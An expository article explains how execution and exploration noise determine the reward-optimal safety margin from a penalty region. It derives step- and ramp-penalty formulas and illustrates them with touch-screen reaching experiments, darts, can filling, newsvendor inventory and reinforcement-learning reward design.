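# How far a learned policy stays from a penalty region, and how action noise sets that distance

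## Why an agent with imperfect aim should aim away from a penalty

A safety margin is the distance between an agent's aim point and a region where landing carries a loss. Agents need one because a thrown dart or a robot's gripper ends up only near the intended place, and if a penalty region is close by, some attempts will land inside it. Psychologists have studied the margin in people who point, reach and throw, and engineers face the same problem in software that learns by trial and error. Wolpert and Landy (2012), in *Motor control is decision-making*, review the research on people. They treat a movement as a decision under risk, in which the mover chooses an aim, chance determines the result, and the best aim is the one with the highest average payoff.

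Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2003) reduced the problem to one simple enough to calculate. A person quickly touches a screen showing two partly overlapping circles, each 9 mm in radius. A touch in the target circle earns 100 points, a touch in the penalty circle loses a fixed amount (0, 100 or 500 points), and a touch in the overlap does both. This is a step penalty, meaning that any crossing, however slight, incurs the full loss. Because the movement is fast, the finger lands a random distance from the aim point. In the model, this error is Gaussian, a bell-shaped scatter centred on the aim point.

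The average score of an aim point $(x,y)$, its expected gain, is each circle's value multiplied by the probability of landing in it:

$$EG(x,y) = 100\cdot P(\text{target}\mid x,y) \;-\; L\cdot P(\text{penalty}\mid x,y)$$

Here $L$ is the size of the penalty, and each probability is the volume of the bell that stands over the circle in question:

$$P(\text{circle}\mid x,y)=\iint_{\text{circle}}\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{(u-x)^2+(v-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)du\,dv$$

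The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how wide the scatter is. Repeating the calculation for every aim point on a fine grid produces a surface called the gain landscape, and the best aim point is where this surface is highest. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* uses this method on a grid of 200 by 200 pixels, with each participant's measured scatter.

Trommershäuser and colleagues computed the landscape for a subject labelled S2, whose touches had a standard deviation of 4.83 mm. With the penalty at zero, the best average S2 could reach was 82.1 points per touch. At a penalty of 100 it was 57.6, and at 500 it was 30.2. The best aim point moved further from the penalty circle each time. (A figure caption in the paper prints 4.83 as the variance, but the paper's table of measurements gives a variance of 23.36 mm², and 4.83 is the square root of that. The scores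 bear the table out. A standard deviation of 4.83 mm puts about 82 touches in 100 inside a circle of 9 mm radius when the person aims at its centre, while a variance of 4.83 mm² would put practically all of them inside.)

A larger penalty justifies aiming farther away because it raises the amount of target probability worth giving up to avoid the penalty circle. Each percentage point of probability on the target is worth one point in all three conditions. Each percentage point on the penalty circle subtracts nothing in the first condition, one point in the second and five in the third. At a penalty of 500, the agent should therefore accept losing as many as five percentage points on the target to remove one from the penalty circle, and it should keep moving its aim away until the next small step would lose more than five for each one removed.

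### Why the losses must be unequal

Noise alone gives no reason to aim off-centre. Suppose a strip 18 mm wide is worth 100 points and a miss scores the same on either side. The average score then depends only on the chance of hitting the strip. If errors are bell-shaped, aiming at the middle gives the best chance, whether the hand is steady or shaky.

Now suppose a miss on either side forfeits the 100 points, and a miss to the right also loses 500. A finger aimed at the middle of the strip is equally likely to miss on either side, so aiming slightly to the left raises the expected score by making the penalized misses less likely. The best shift grows with the noise. It is 0.4 mm left of centre when $\sigma$ is 2 mm, 1.6 mm when it is 4 mm and 3.6 mm when it is 6 mm, so doubling the noise from 2 to 4 mm quadruples the shift. An agent with almost no noise can aim at the centre.

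Most practical cases have this lopsided form, and the best outcomes often lie right beside the worst. Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026), in *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, built such a task for eye movements. Participants looked at a horizontal bar, one half of which gave a reward and the other a penalty. Both amounts rose towards the middle, and the penalty was twice the reward. The largest reward was therefore next to the largest penalty, and how close to the dividing line a person should aim depended on how much their eye movements scattered. Wolf and colleagues compare this to a penalty kick in soccer, where an accurate player can aim near the post and a less accurate one should aim further inside. Researchers have no consensus on whether people adjust their aim in the best way.

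### The same problem for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by acting and receiving scores. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores, which in the touch-screen task is the list of points for each circle. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation, such as a person's habit of aiming 3 mm left of the target's centre. The expected value of an action is its average reward over all the outcomes chance could produce. The agent's goal is usually stated as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over time, where later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones (Na and Lee, 2026, *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*).

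These definitions leave open where the randomness comes from, and for the margin the source matters. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, split an agent into a part that decides and a part that executes. The first part selects a target action. The second adds a random perturbation, and the world responds to the sum. That perturbation is execution noise, and the value of a target action $a$ in a situation $s$ is the average reward over it:

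$$V(a,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[R(s,a+\varepsilon)\right]$$

The aim point is the outcome the policy would produce if its action were executed without error. Execution noise comes from the arm, the motor or the road surface, and it remains after training ends.

Many training methods deliberately add random variation, called exploration noise, to a learner's actions, because a learner that always repeated its current best guess would never find out whether a neighbouring action was better. *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) describes one common scheme, in which the program computes its preferred action, adds a random number from a bell-shaped distribution and tries the result. Engineers can switch this noise off once the policy is good enough. While it is on, it scatters outcomes around the aim point just as a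 trembling hand would, so an agent that learns from the resulting scores has the same reason to stay away from a penalty.

### Noise blurs the reward

With one decision to make along a single line, the expected value of aiming at $a$ is

$$EG(a)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} R(x)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(x-a)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)dx$$

Psychologists use this formula for reaching movements, for instance in *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning*, and Nachum and colleagues arrive at it for a learning program. The value of an aim point is a weighted average of the rewards around it, with the nearest places counting most. Mathematicians call this a convolution. Gaussian blur in photo software does the same to an image, mixing each pixel's colour with its neighbours' so that sharp outlines become gradual.

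Blurring makes the expected loss rise gradually near the edge of a penalty region. Suppose that every landing beyond a straight edge loses 500 points. If the agent aims exactly at the edge, half of its attempts cross and the average loss is 250 points. If it aims one standard deviation back from the edge, about 16 per cent cross and the average loss is 79 points. The average loss falls to 11 points at two standard deviations and to less than one point at three. The reward function contains no penalty on the safe side of the edge, but the agent still loses points on average when it aims there, and this loss extends farther from the edge as $\sigma$ increases. For subject S2, two standard deviations are 9.7 mm, which is more than the radius of the target.

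The slope is useful to a learning program. Many training methods work by nudging the policy in whichever direction the average reward rises. A step penalty gives them no such direction, since the reward is flat on both sides of the edge and jumps in between. Na and Lee build their method on the fact that the blurred version of such a reward has a well-defined gradient everywhere. However, blurring can never raise the reward's maximum, so a noisy agent's best average is at most what a perfectly accurate agent could get. S2's 82.1 points, out of a possible 100 and with no penalty in force, are an example.

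Blur can also move the peak a long way, as it does in darts. The triple 20 is the most valuable field, and Tibshirani, Price and Taylor observe in *A Statistician Plays Darts* that most players aim for it whatever their skill, although this is not always the best strategy. Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024), in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, computed the blurred board for spreads from 0.1 to 15 cm. The best aim lies in the triple 20 for standard deviations below 1.6 cm. Above that value it jumps to the triple 19, in another part of the board, and as the spread grows further it moves across the 7 and the 16 towards the bull's eye. No field on a dartboard subtracts points, but low-scoring neighbours have a similar effect to a penalty. The 20 sits between the 1 and the 5, and the 19 between the 3 and the 7, so a stray dart loses fewer points on average around the 19.

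Outside darts, too, a slight increase in noise can make the best aim jump where two separate places offer nearly equal averages. The best aim also depends on the direction of the error. When a player's sideways spread is twice the vertical one, Füllgraf and Gemmer find that the triple 20 stops being the best aim once the smaller spread passes 0.9 cm. When the vertical spread is the larger, the triple 20 remains the best aim up to 1.8 cm. A single $\sigma$ is therefore an approximation whenever errors are wider in one direction than the other.

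Enough noise can remove a good spot from the reward landscape. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that a noisy policy blurs the landscape according to the heat equation, with the variance of the noise in the role of time. A narrow region of high reward therefore fades into its surroundings as a small hot spot would. In their experiments, training a simulated hopping robot to stand failed when the noise was too small, because the landscape stayed too rugged to climb, and also when it was too large, because the blur had removed the solution. Too much noise can likewise hide a thin safe corridor between two penalty regions, because the average reward for aiming at the corridor becomes similar to that for aiming at the penalty regions.

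The argument so far covers a single decision. When an agent acts repeatedly, noise in its later actions also lowers the value of its present ones. Na and Lee point out that calculating an action's long-run value requires including the noise at every future step; in general, one cannot calculate the values for an agent without noise and then average them over the noise.

### Three margins

The margin, $m$, is the distance from the aim point to the edge of the penalty region, and the crossing rate, $p$, is the probability that a single action lands inside it. For a straight edge and Gaussian noise, either can be computed from the other once $\sigma$ is known. People also use "margin" for other quantities, and mixing them up causes much confusion about cautious or reckless policies.

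The reward-optimal margin maximises expected reward under the reward function as written. It rarely reduces the crossing rate to zero. In the reaching task of *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, participants had to stop short of a boundary line. The best possible strategy for someone with a standard deviation of 2 cm still overshot the line on 3.9 per cent of attempts. Assuming Gaussian error, that strategy aims about 3.5 cm short of the line. Aiming even further from the line would have prevented some of those overshoots but lost more points than it saved.

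The intended margin is the one that gives the crossing rate the designer will accept. It depends on that rate and on $\sigma$, not on the points in the reward function. Suppose the boundary in the reaching task were the edge of a workbench, and its owner would accept one crossing in a thousand. The intended margin would be 6.2 cm, and an agent that maximised its score perfectly would cross the edge 39 times as often as the owner allowed. If the owner would accept one crossing in ten, the intended margin would be only 2.6 cm, and the same agent would leave almost a centimetre of usable bench untouched.

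The observed margin is the distance that a trained policy actually keeps between its aim point and the edge of the penalty region. Experimenters cannot see the aim point directly, so they usually estimate it from the average landing point over many attempts. The observed margin may differ from the reward-optimal margin because the learner had too little experience, or because the noise has changed since training. If the policy in the example aimed 3 cm from the edge instead of 3.5 cm, its crossing rate would rise from 3.9 to 6.7 per cent.

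If the observed margin is smaller than the designer intended, the agent enters the penalty region more often than the designer accepted, and if it is larger, the agent gives up space it could have used. Wolpert and Landy describe an everyday case of the larger margin, in which people reaching around an obstacle leave more clearance when their movements are less certain, and so take a longer path. Too large a margin is harder to notice than too small a one, because an overcautious agent causes no accidents and logs don't record the reward it missed.

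An observed margin can be wrong for two reasons, which need different repairs. If the reward-optimal margin differs from the intended one, the reward function is at fault, and better training will only bring the policy closer to the wrong margin. If the policy misses the reward-optimal margin, the cause is the training or a change in noise, and a new penalty would not address it. The two errors can also cancel, because a penalty that is too weak makes the reward-optimal margin too small, while imperfect training may keep the policy farther away than is optimal. The policy may then sit at the intended margin until better training moves it too close to the penalty region.

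## Calculating the best margin for a given noise level

A factory that fills cans by weight faces a simple form of the margin problem. Every can must hold a legal minimum, the weights vary randomly around the machine's setting, and each gram above the minimum is product given away. Operations researchers call this the canning problem. Golhar studies a version where the weights are Gaussian and the factory empties and refills every underweight can at a fixed cost. Jordan (2006) seeks the target weight that minimises the combined cost of give-away and of scrap or rework.

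Suppose a gram of product costs 1 cent and the factory scraps underweight cans, each of which would have sold for $1. The machine's setting is the aim point, and the legal minimum is the edge of the penalty region. The gain rate $k$ is the reward for each unit of distance the aim point moves closer to the edge. Lowering the setting by a gram saves 1 cent, so $k$ is 1 cent per gram. The step penalty $L$ is the lost sale, 100 cents.

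### A fixed loss for any crossing

If a perfectly placed landing on the edge counts as zero, the expected reward of aiming a distance $m$ short of the edge is

$$E(m) = -km - L\,\Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the reward the agent gives up by staying back. Random error doesn't change its average, because overshooting gains as much reward as undershooting by the same distance loses. In the second term, $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a Gaussian error falls below a given number of standard deviations, so $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$ is the crossing rate $p$.

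The best margin lies where the slope of $E$ is zero:

$$\frac{dE}{dm} = -k + \frac{L}{\sigma}\,\varphi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varphi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) = \frac{k\sigma}{L}$$

Here $\varphi$, the density of $\Phi$, is the height of the bell curve at a given number of standard deviations from its centre. Retreating by one more small unit loses $k$, but it also reduces the probability of landing in the penalty region, which lowers the expected penalty by $L$ times that reduction. The reduction shrinks with distance from the edge, so retreating further is worthwhile close to the edge but not far from it.

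The density has the formula $\varphi(z) = e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives the margin directly:

$$m = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{L}{k\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

If the filling machine has a standard deviation of 2 g, the fraction inside the logarithm is 19.95 and its logarithm is 2.99. Twice that is 5.99, whose square root is 2.45, and multiplying by 2 g gives a margin of 4.89 g. With that margin, about one can in 139 is underweight.

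Reaching experiments offer a check on the formula. In the task of *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning*, the score rises as the hand stops closer to a line 30 cm away, but is zero if the hand crosses the line or moves less than 7 cm. If the score rises evenly from zero at 7 cm to its maximum at the line, crossing the line loses as many points as 23 cm of movement earns. For a standard deviation of 2 cm, the formula then gives a margin of 3.5 cm and a crossing rate of 4.0 per cent, close to the best strategy's 3.9 per cent in the similar task of *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*.

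### More noise, more crossings

The values below are original calculations from the formula, with $k = 1$ and $L = 100$. The last column is the reward given up by staying back plus the average loss from crossings. This sum is how much noise reduces the agent's average reward.

| Noise σ | Best margin m | Margin in standard deviations | Crossing rate p | Average cost of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
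| 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.33% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.89 | 2.45 | 0.72% | 5.6 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 2.04 | 2.1% | 12.3 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 1.66 | 4.8% | 21.4 |
| 20 | 23.5 | 1.18 | 12% | 35.5 |
| 24.2 | 24.2 | 1.00 | 16% | 40.1 |
| 30 | 22.7 | 0.76 | 23% | 45.2 |

The margin grows more slowly than the noise. Between the first row and the fifth, the noise increases twentyfold and the margin less than ninefold, so the crossing rate rises from one in 300 to one in eight. The agent is a perfect optimiser in every row, but it crosses more often at higher noise because it must give up more reward for each standard deviation of margin, while the loss from a crossing stays at 100. An engineer who moves an agent to a less precise robot and retrains it perfectly should therefore expect more crossings, even though the agent keeps a larger margin.

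The best margin is largest near $\sigma = 24$, where it equals one standard deviation, and then shrinks. It reaches zero near $\sigma = 40$, where the agent aims at the edge and crosses half the time. Above that noise level, any margin gives up more reward than it saves in penalties. In general, the margin peaks at $\sigma = 0.242\,L/k$ and reaches zero at $\sigma = 0.399\,L/k$, where $L/k$ is the distance over which the gain in reward would exactly offset one penalty. The best margin for a step penalty is therefore never more than about a quarter of that distance, whatever the noise.

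These two points depend on the reward beyond the edge. The formula assumes that reward keeps rising at rate $k$ there, with the penalty subtracted. If reward instead stops rising at the edge, the margin peaks at about 29, near $\sigma = 35$, and vanishes near $\sigma = 80$. At low noise the two versions give nearly the same margin, because few landings cross the edge.

When the noise is small, setting the margin too small reduces the average reward more than setting it too large by the same amount. At $\sigma = 1$, a margin one unit below the best reduces the average reward by 3.0 points, and a margin one unit above reduces it by 0.7. At $\sigma = 20$, a margin ten units below the best reduces it by 3.0 points, and a margin ten units above reduces it by 2.7. An agent with little noise and a rough estimate of its best margin should therefore err toward a larger margin, while a very noisy agent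 gains little by doing so.

The last column also shows that halving the noise from 10 to 5 raises the average reward by about 9 points per action, most of which comes from working closer to the edge. Chemical engineers use the same reasoning to justify spending on control equipment. A guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) says that the most profitable operating point usually lies at a constraint, but disturbances force the plant to keep some distance from it, which always costs money. Control Global's *Risky Business* gives the example of a refinery choosing the pour point of its gas oil, the temperature below which the oil no longer flows. Profit peaks at 100 cents per barrel at 30 °C, but only perfect control could achieve that. In the example, the pour point is centred on 28 °C with a standard deviation of 1.25 °C, so the margin is 1.6 standard deviations. If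 the scatter is Gaussian, about 5 per cent of the oil has a pour point above 30 °C.

### When crossing on purpose pays

The slope is zero at two points, one on each side of the edge and equally far from it. The point before the edge is a local maximum, and the point beyond it is a local minimum, where the agent incurs the penalty on most attempts for little extra reward. If the agent aims deeper still, the crossing rate barely rises, while the reward keeps growing at rate $k$.

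If the ground beyond the edge is worth more than $L$, the best policy is to cross deliberately. With $k = 1$ and $L = 100$, a perfectly accurate agent should cross if the reward keeps rising for more than 100 units past the edge. A noisy agent should cross for a shorter distance than that, because it already loses some reward by staying on the safe side. At $\sigma = 10$, the best aim on the safe side leaves it 21.4 points below the reward at the edge. Aiming 79 units past the edge leaves it 21 points below, since it gains 79 and almost always loses 100. At $\sigma = 20$, the break-even point is about 65 units past the edge.

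An observed crossing rate near 100 per cent suggests that the reward function makes crossing worth the penalty, in which case a margin calculation does not apply. Similarly, a driver who would lose a day's business by parking legally may pay the parking fine every day, however accurately he can park. Designers can check in advance whether crossing is worth the penalty by comparing the best reward available inside the penalty region, minus $L$, with the expected reward of the local optimum.

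### A loss that grows with depth

Many losses depend on how far the agent goes past the edge. A car that drifts 10 cm over a lane marking usually does less harm than one that drifts 2 m. A ramp penalty represents this with a loss that starts at zero at the edge and grows with the depth of the crossing. Suppose that reward rises at rate $k$ up to the edge and falls at rate $c$ beyond it. Moving the aim point forward by a small unit gains $k$ whenever the landing is short of the edge and loses $c$ whenever it is past the edge. The gains and losses balance when

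$$k(1-p) = cp \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{k}{k+c}$$

The noise does not appear in this result. The best crossing rate is the same for a steady agent and a shaky one, and the margin is an exact multiple of the standard deviation:

$$m = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{c}{k+c}\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $k = 1$ and $c = 9$, the agent should aim $1.28\sigma$ short of the edge, so that it crosses on 10 per cent of attempts. If $c$ equals $k$, it should aim at the edge, and if $c$ is smaller, it should aim beyond it. The rate $c$ is the net fall in reward, so if the gain continues past the edge while the penalty grows at rate $r$, then $c = r - k$ and the best crossing rate is $k/r$.

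A ramp and a step penalty that give the same margin at one noise level can give very different margins at another. At $\sigma = 1$, a ramp with $c = 301$ gives a margin of 2.72, the same as the step. At $\sigma = 20$, the ramp gives 54.3 and the step gives 23.5. The crossing rate stays at 0.33 per cent under the ramp but rises to 12 per cent under the step. Noisier agents cross more deeply, so the average penalty per crossing grows in proportion to the noise under the ramp, but not under the step.

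Inventory theorists know the ramp rule as the newsvendor result. A newspaper seller must decide how many copies to buy before knowing demand. The seller loses a fixed amount for each unsold copy and a fixed amount for each customer who leaves without one. According to *125 years of inventory management, 100 years of EOQ*, a history of the field, Edgeworth published the first version in 1888, for managing cash reserves. According to the same history, the best probability of not running out takes the same form under all the standard ordering rules.

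*Inventory Systems*, a chapter from a logistics course at Georgia Tech, derives the result and works through an example. A street vendor buys championship T-shirts for $5 and sells them for $15. Demand averages 100 shirts, with a standard deviation of 30, and unsold shirts are worth nothing. Each unsold shirt loses the vendor $5, and each sale missed for lack of stock loses $10 of profit. The vendor should therefore buy 113 shirts and run out one time in three. If another trader would take the leftovers at $3 each, an unsold shirt would lose only $2, and the vendor should buy 129 shirts and run out one time in six.

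The vendor's margin is the surplus over average demand, 13 or 29 shirts, and a shortage corresponds to crossing the edge. Here the vendor controls the stock exactly and demand, which is the edge, varies at random, but the calculation is the same because only the difference between stock and demand matters. It therefore also applies to a robot that moves precisely but is unsure where the edge is. If the robot has independent errors in both movement and perception, their variances add, so standard deviations of 3 and 4 give a combined standard deviation of 5.

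Counting crossings and measuring their depth can lead to different margins. In an example from the same chapter, a warehouse faces a demand of 40 units in each of four ordering cycles. It runs short in two of them, by 20 units and by 10. Half of the cycles had a shortage, yet the warehouse met 81 per cent of demand immediately from stock. *125 years of inventory management* describes companies that set a target for the share of demand met from stock but apply the formula for the share of cycles without a shortage. They end up holding far too much stock, which corresponds to an unnecessarily large margin.

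Some penalties fall between a step and a ramp. In *Optimal Service Level Formula (Supply Chain)*, the software company Lokad assumes that the average shortage equals one standard deviation of the forecast error, $\sigma$. It uses this rule of thumb because, in its experience, large errors are more common than a bell curve would predict. If each missing unit costs $M$, a shortage then costs $M\sigma$, which amounts to a step penalty that grows with the noise. Putting $L = M\sigma$ into the step formula cancels $\sigma$ inside the logarithm, so the margin becomes proportional to the noise, as it is for a ramp. The margin can still vanish, since Lokad concludes that holding no stock is most profitable when $M$ is less than about 2.5 times the cost of holding a unit.

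In Lokad's example, a carton of milk costs 45 cents when it is missing and 1.6 cents to hold for the four days until the next delivery. The best chance of having stock is 98.5 per cent. (Lokad prints the holding cost as 0.0055 euros, but its own inputs, 4/365 of 1.50 euros, give 0.0164, and only the larger figure leads to 98.5 per cent.)

A reward function can also combine a fixed loss with a ramp. With $k = 1$, $L = 100$ and a fall of 9 per unit beyond the edge, the best margin at $\sigma = 20$ is about 33, which is larger than it would be with either part alone. The crossing rate is then 4.9 per cent. As long as the ramp is steeper than the gain, the margin never shrinks to zero.

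### Many passes, one gain

The calculations so far pair one gain with one risk. Now suppose that a company lays a track for a robot beside a drop. Each unit closer to the edge saves money once, during construction, while every trip along the track risks a fall. For $N$ trips the expected reward is

$$E(m) = -km - NL\,\Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

The best margin for $N$ trips is the same as for a single trip with a penalty $N$ times as large. For 100 trips at $\sigma = 1$, it rises from 2.72 to 4.07. If the company kept the single-trip margin, it should expect 0.33 falls and an average total penalty of 33 points, with a 28 per cent chance of at least one fall. At 4.07, that chance is about 0.2 per cent. The margin grows by only half for a hundredfold increase in exposure because the Gaussian curve falls steeply at that distance. If every trip earned its own gain from running close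 to the edge, the total gain and the expected penalty would grow in proportion, and the best margin would stay at 2.72.

Inventory theory contains the same adjustment for a ramp penalty. A company pays to hold its reserve stock all year, but risks a shortage only near the end of each ordering cycle. *Inventory Systems* uses an annual demand of 200 units, a holding cost of $2 per unit per year and a shortage cost of $25 per unit. Ordering 100 units at a time gives two cycles a year and a best shortage rate of 4 per cent per cycle, while ordering 50 gives four cycles and a best rate of 2 per cent. The expected number of shortages per year is 0.08 in both cases.

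A crossing may also end the agent's run, as when a robot falls and cannot continue. The agent then also loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. If it expects another 400 points, the effective penalty is 500 instead of 100, and the best margin at $\sigma = 1$ is 3.25. The expected future reward shrinks towards the end of the run, so the margin should fall back towards 2.72. Working closer to the edge late in the run therefore maximizes expected reward, though it may look careless to an observer.

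### The shape of the tail

Two machines with the same standard deviation can need different margins, because the standard deviation measures typical errors and crossings at a safe distance come from rare, large ones. For a step penalty and any smooth, single-peaked error distribution, the best margin is the distance at which the error density has fallen to $k/L$. The next table, also an original calculation, compares five error distributions, all with $\sigma = 1$, $k = 1$ and $L = 100$.

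| Error shape | Best margin, one pass | Crossing rate | Best margin, 100 passes | Crossing rate per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Triangular | 2.39 | 0.03% | 2.45 | almost 0 |
| Gaussian | 2.72 | 0.33% | 4.07 | 0.0023% |
| Laplace | 3.01 | 0.71% | 6.27 | 0.0071% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.64 | 0.98% | 8.88 | 0.030% |

Uniform and triangular errors have a largest possible size, and Jordan solved the canning problem for both. With uniform errors, which are equally likely anywhere within a fixed range, the agent keeps a margin equal to the largest error, so it never crosses into the penalty region and a heavier penalty doesn't change the margin. The Laplace and Student distributions have heavier tails than the Gaussian, meaning that large errors are more common for the same standard deviation, so they better model a gripper that usually places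 objects accurately but occasionally slips.

Heavy-tailed errors can need a smaller or larger margin than Gaussian errors, depending on the number of passes. In the single-pass column, the Student distribution needs a slightly smaller margin than the Gaussian, because most of its errors are small and the margin needed to guard against its few large ones would be too wide to be worthwhile. With 100 passes, it needs more than twice the Gaussian margin. If a designer assumed Gaussian errors and chose 4.07, but the errors followed the Student distribution, the agent would cross on 0.29 per cent of passes instead of 0.0023 per cent, about 125 times as often. A few dozen test runs would be unlikely to reveal the mistake. Margins meant to make crossings rarer depend more on errors that have hardly ever been observed.

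The ramp rule is less fragile because its best crossing rate, $k/(k+c)$, is the same for errors of any continuous shape. The agent needs to know only how large a margin produces that rate. In *Inventory Systems*, a news vendor records the demand for a weekly magazine over 52 weeks. Each missed sale loses 50 cents and each unsold copy loses 15, so the stock should meet the whole demand in 77 per cent of weeks. The vendor reads the answer, 15 copies, from this record without assuming a bell curve, which works because 77 per cent lies well within the range of 52 observations. If the ramp were so steep that the best rate was one crossing in 10,000, the agent would again depend on a tail it had not seen.

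Leaving out a source of error can make a margin as inaccurate as assuming the wrong error distribution. The usual safety-stock formula assumes that a company reorders at the moment its stock reaches the trigger level, but a large sale often takes the stock below that level first. *125 years of inventory management* simulates a company whose demand averages 500 units during the delivery time. To avoid running out in 95 per cent of cycles, the formula sets the trigger at 684 units, a margin of 184. The simulated company avoided running out in only 84 per cent of cycles. To reach 95 per cent, it needed a trigger of 777, a margin of 277. The equivalent mistake for a robot would be to measure the error in its arm's movement and ignore the error in where the arm starts.

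### Noise that depends on the target

The formulas also assume that the noise is the same wherever the agent aims, which may not be true. Füllgraf and Gemmer note that professional darts players' throws spread more sideways when they aim at the top or bottom of the board, and more up and down when they aim at its left or right side. Haugh and Wang (2020), in *Play Like the Pros?*, estimated a separate skill model for each of the world's top 16 players, using matches from the 2019 season. They also let the best target depend on the opponent's score and strategy, because a player scores points only to win the match.

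Along a single line, noise that varies with the aim point changes the condition for the best margin to

$$\varphi(z)\,(1 - z\,\sigma') = \frac{k\sigma}{L}, \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma'$ is the change in the standard deviation for each unit of extra margin. If stopping earlier makes the movement steadier, $\sigma'$ is negative, and extra margin reduces the noise as well as adding distance. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 at the edge and falls by 0.1 for each unit of margin. The best margin is then 4.17, where the standard deviation is 1.58 and the crossing rate is 0.43 per cent. The basic formula would give 4.89 for a constant standard deviation of 2, which is too large, and 4.02 for a constant 1.58, which is slightly too small.

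No short formula gives the best aim on a surface with many regions, such as a dartboard, so it has to be found from a gain landscape, as in the touch-screen task. Tibshirani and colleagues offer players a program that computes this landscape from the scores of about 50 darts thrown at the double bullseye. Füllgraf and Gemmer calculate that adjusting one's aim can gain up to 7.5 points per three darts compared with always aiming at the triple 20. According to The Conversation's report on Tibshirani's work, a poor player who aims at the triple 20 averages 10.2 points per dart, less than the 12.8 from throwing at random.

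An amateur can estimate whether to aim at the triple 20 without calculating a standard deviation. In Füllgraf and Gemmer's model, a player whose darts spread equally in all directions should stop aiming there when a circle that catches half his darts has a radius of more than about 1.8 cm. For spreads of about 6 cm or more, aiming at the best point scores barely more than aiming at the bull's eye.

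### A corridor with losses on both sides

If penalty regions lie on both sides of a path, retreating from one edge means approaching the other. For a corridor of width $W$, with the same step penalty on each side and a gain for moving towards one edge, the condition for the best margin from that edge is

$$\varphi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) - \varphi\left(\frac{W-m}{\sigma}\right) = \frac{k\sigma}{L}$$

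In a wide corridor the second term is close to zero and the one-sided formula applies. With $k = 1$, $L = 100$ and $\sigma = 1$, a corridor 6 units wide gives a margin of 2.66, close to the one-sided value of 2.72. In a corridor 4 units wide, the agent should aim 1.95 units from the favoured edge, almost in the middle, and it crosses one of the edges on 4.6 per cent of attempts.

Two unequal penalties push the aim away from the middle. With no gain for moving either way and a larger loss $L_1$ on one side than the loss $L_2$ on the other, the best aim shifts towards the cheaper side by

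$$\frac{\sigma^2}{W}\ln\frac{L_1}{L_2}$$

The shift is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so doubling the noise quadrupled it for the 18 mm strip, where a miss lost 100 points on the left and 600 on the right, counting the forfeited reward. Once the standard deviation exceeds 9.5 mm, the best aim point for that strip lies outside it, to its left, where a miss loses fewer points.

The crossing rate is lowest when the agent aims for the middle of the corridor, where it is $2\Phi(-W/2\sigma)$. For a corridor four standard deviations wide, that is 4.55 per cent. Reducing the rate to one in a thousand requires a corridor at least 6.6 standard deviations wide, or an agent with less action noise. Raising the penalty cannot lower the rate for an agent that already aims for the middle, but it can change which route the agent takes. At $L = 100$, a pass through the narrow corridor loses about 4.6 points on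 average, so a detour that loses 10 points is not worth taking. At $L = 1000$, the corridor loses about 46 points, so the agent should take the detour.

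## Setting the penalty so that the policy respects the intended boundary

Designers usually face the calculation in reverse. They know how often the agent may cross the edge, and they need the penalty that produces this crossing rate. Solving the slope condition for the step penalty gives

$$L=\frac{k\sigma}{\varphi(z)}, \qquad z=-\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $p$ is the accepted crossing rate, and $z$ is the distance from the edge, in standard deviations, at which the probability of crossing is $p$. For one crossing in a thousand, $z$ is 3.09. The height of the bell curve at that distance is 0.00337, so with $k = \sigma = 1$ the penalty must be $1/0.00337$, or about 297. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

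| Accepted crossing rate p | Margin in standard deviations | Penalty L for k = σ = 1 | Average penalty per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 297 | 0.30 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 2,530 | 0.25 |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 22,300 | 0.22 |

Making crossings ten times rarer requires a penalty seven to nine times as large. Each tenfold reduction moves the agent only slightly farther from the boundary, by about half a standard deviation at the bottom of the table. The agent's average penalty also falls, because crossings decrease by a larger factor than the penalty increases.

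In the reaching task with a standard deviation of 2 cm, each centimetre earned one point and an overshoot lost about 23 points. The workbench owner who accepts one crossing in a thousand reaches would need a penalty of 594 points, about 26 times as much, while the owner who accepts one in ten would need only 11.4, about half the task's penalty.

The penalty has to grow in proportion to $k\sigma$, the reward for moving one standard deviation closer to the edge, so a penalty copied from a task with a different $k\sigma$ produces a different boundary. If a designer takes a penalty of 297 from a task with $k = \sigma = 1$ and uses it on a robot with twice the noise, the crossing rate rises from 0.1 to 0.21 per cent. If the reward per unit of distance is also ten times larger, the rate is 3.0 per cent. But rough estimates of $k$ and $\sigma$ are usually good enough. In the original task, a designer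 who underestimates the noise by 20 per cent sets a penalty of 238, and the agent crosses on 0.13 per cent of actions instead of 0.1 per cent.

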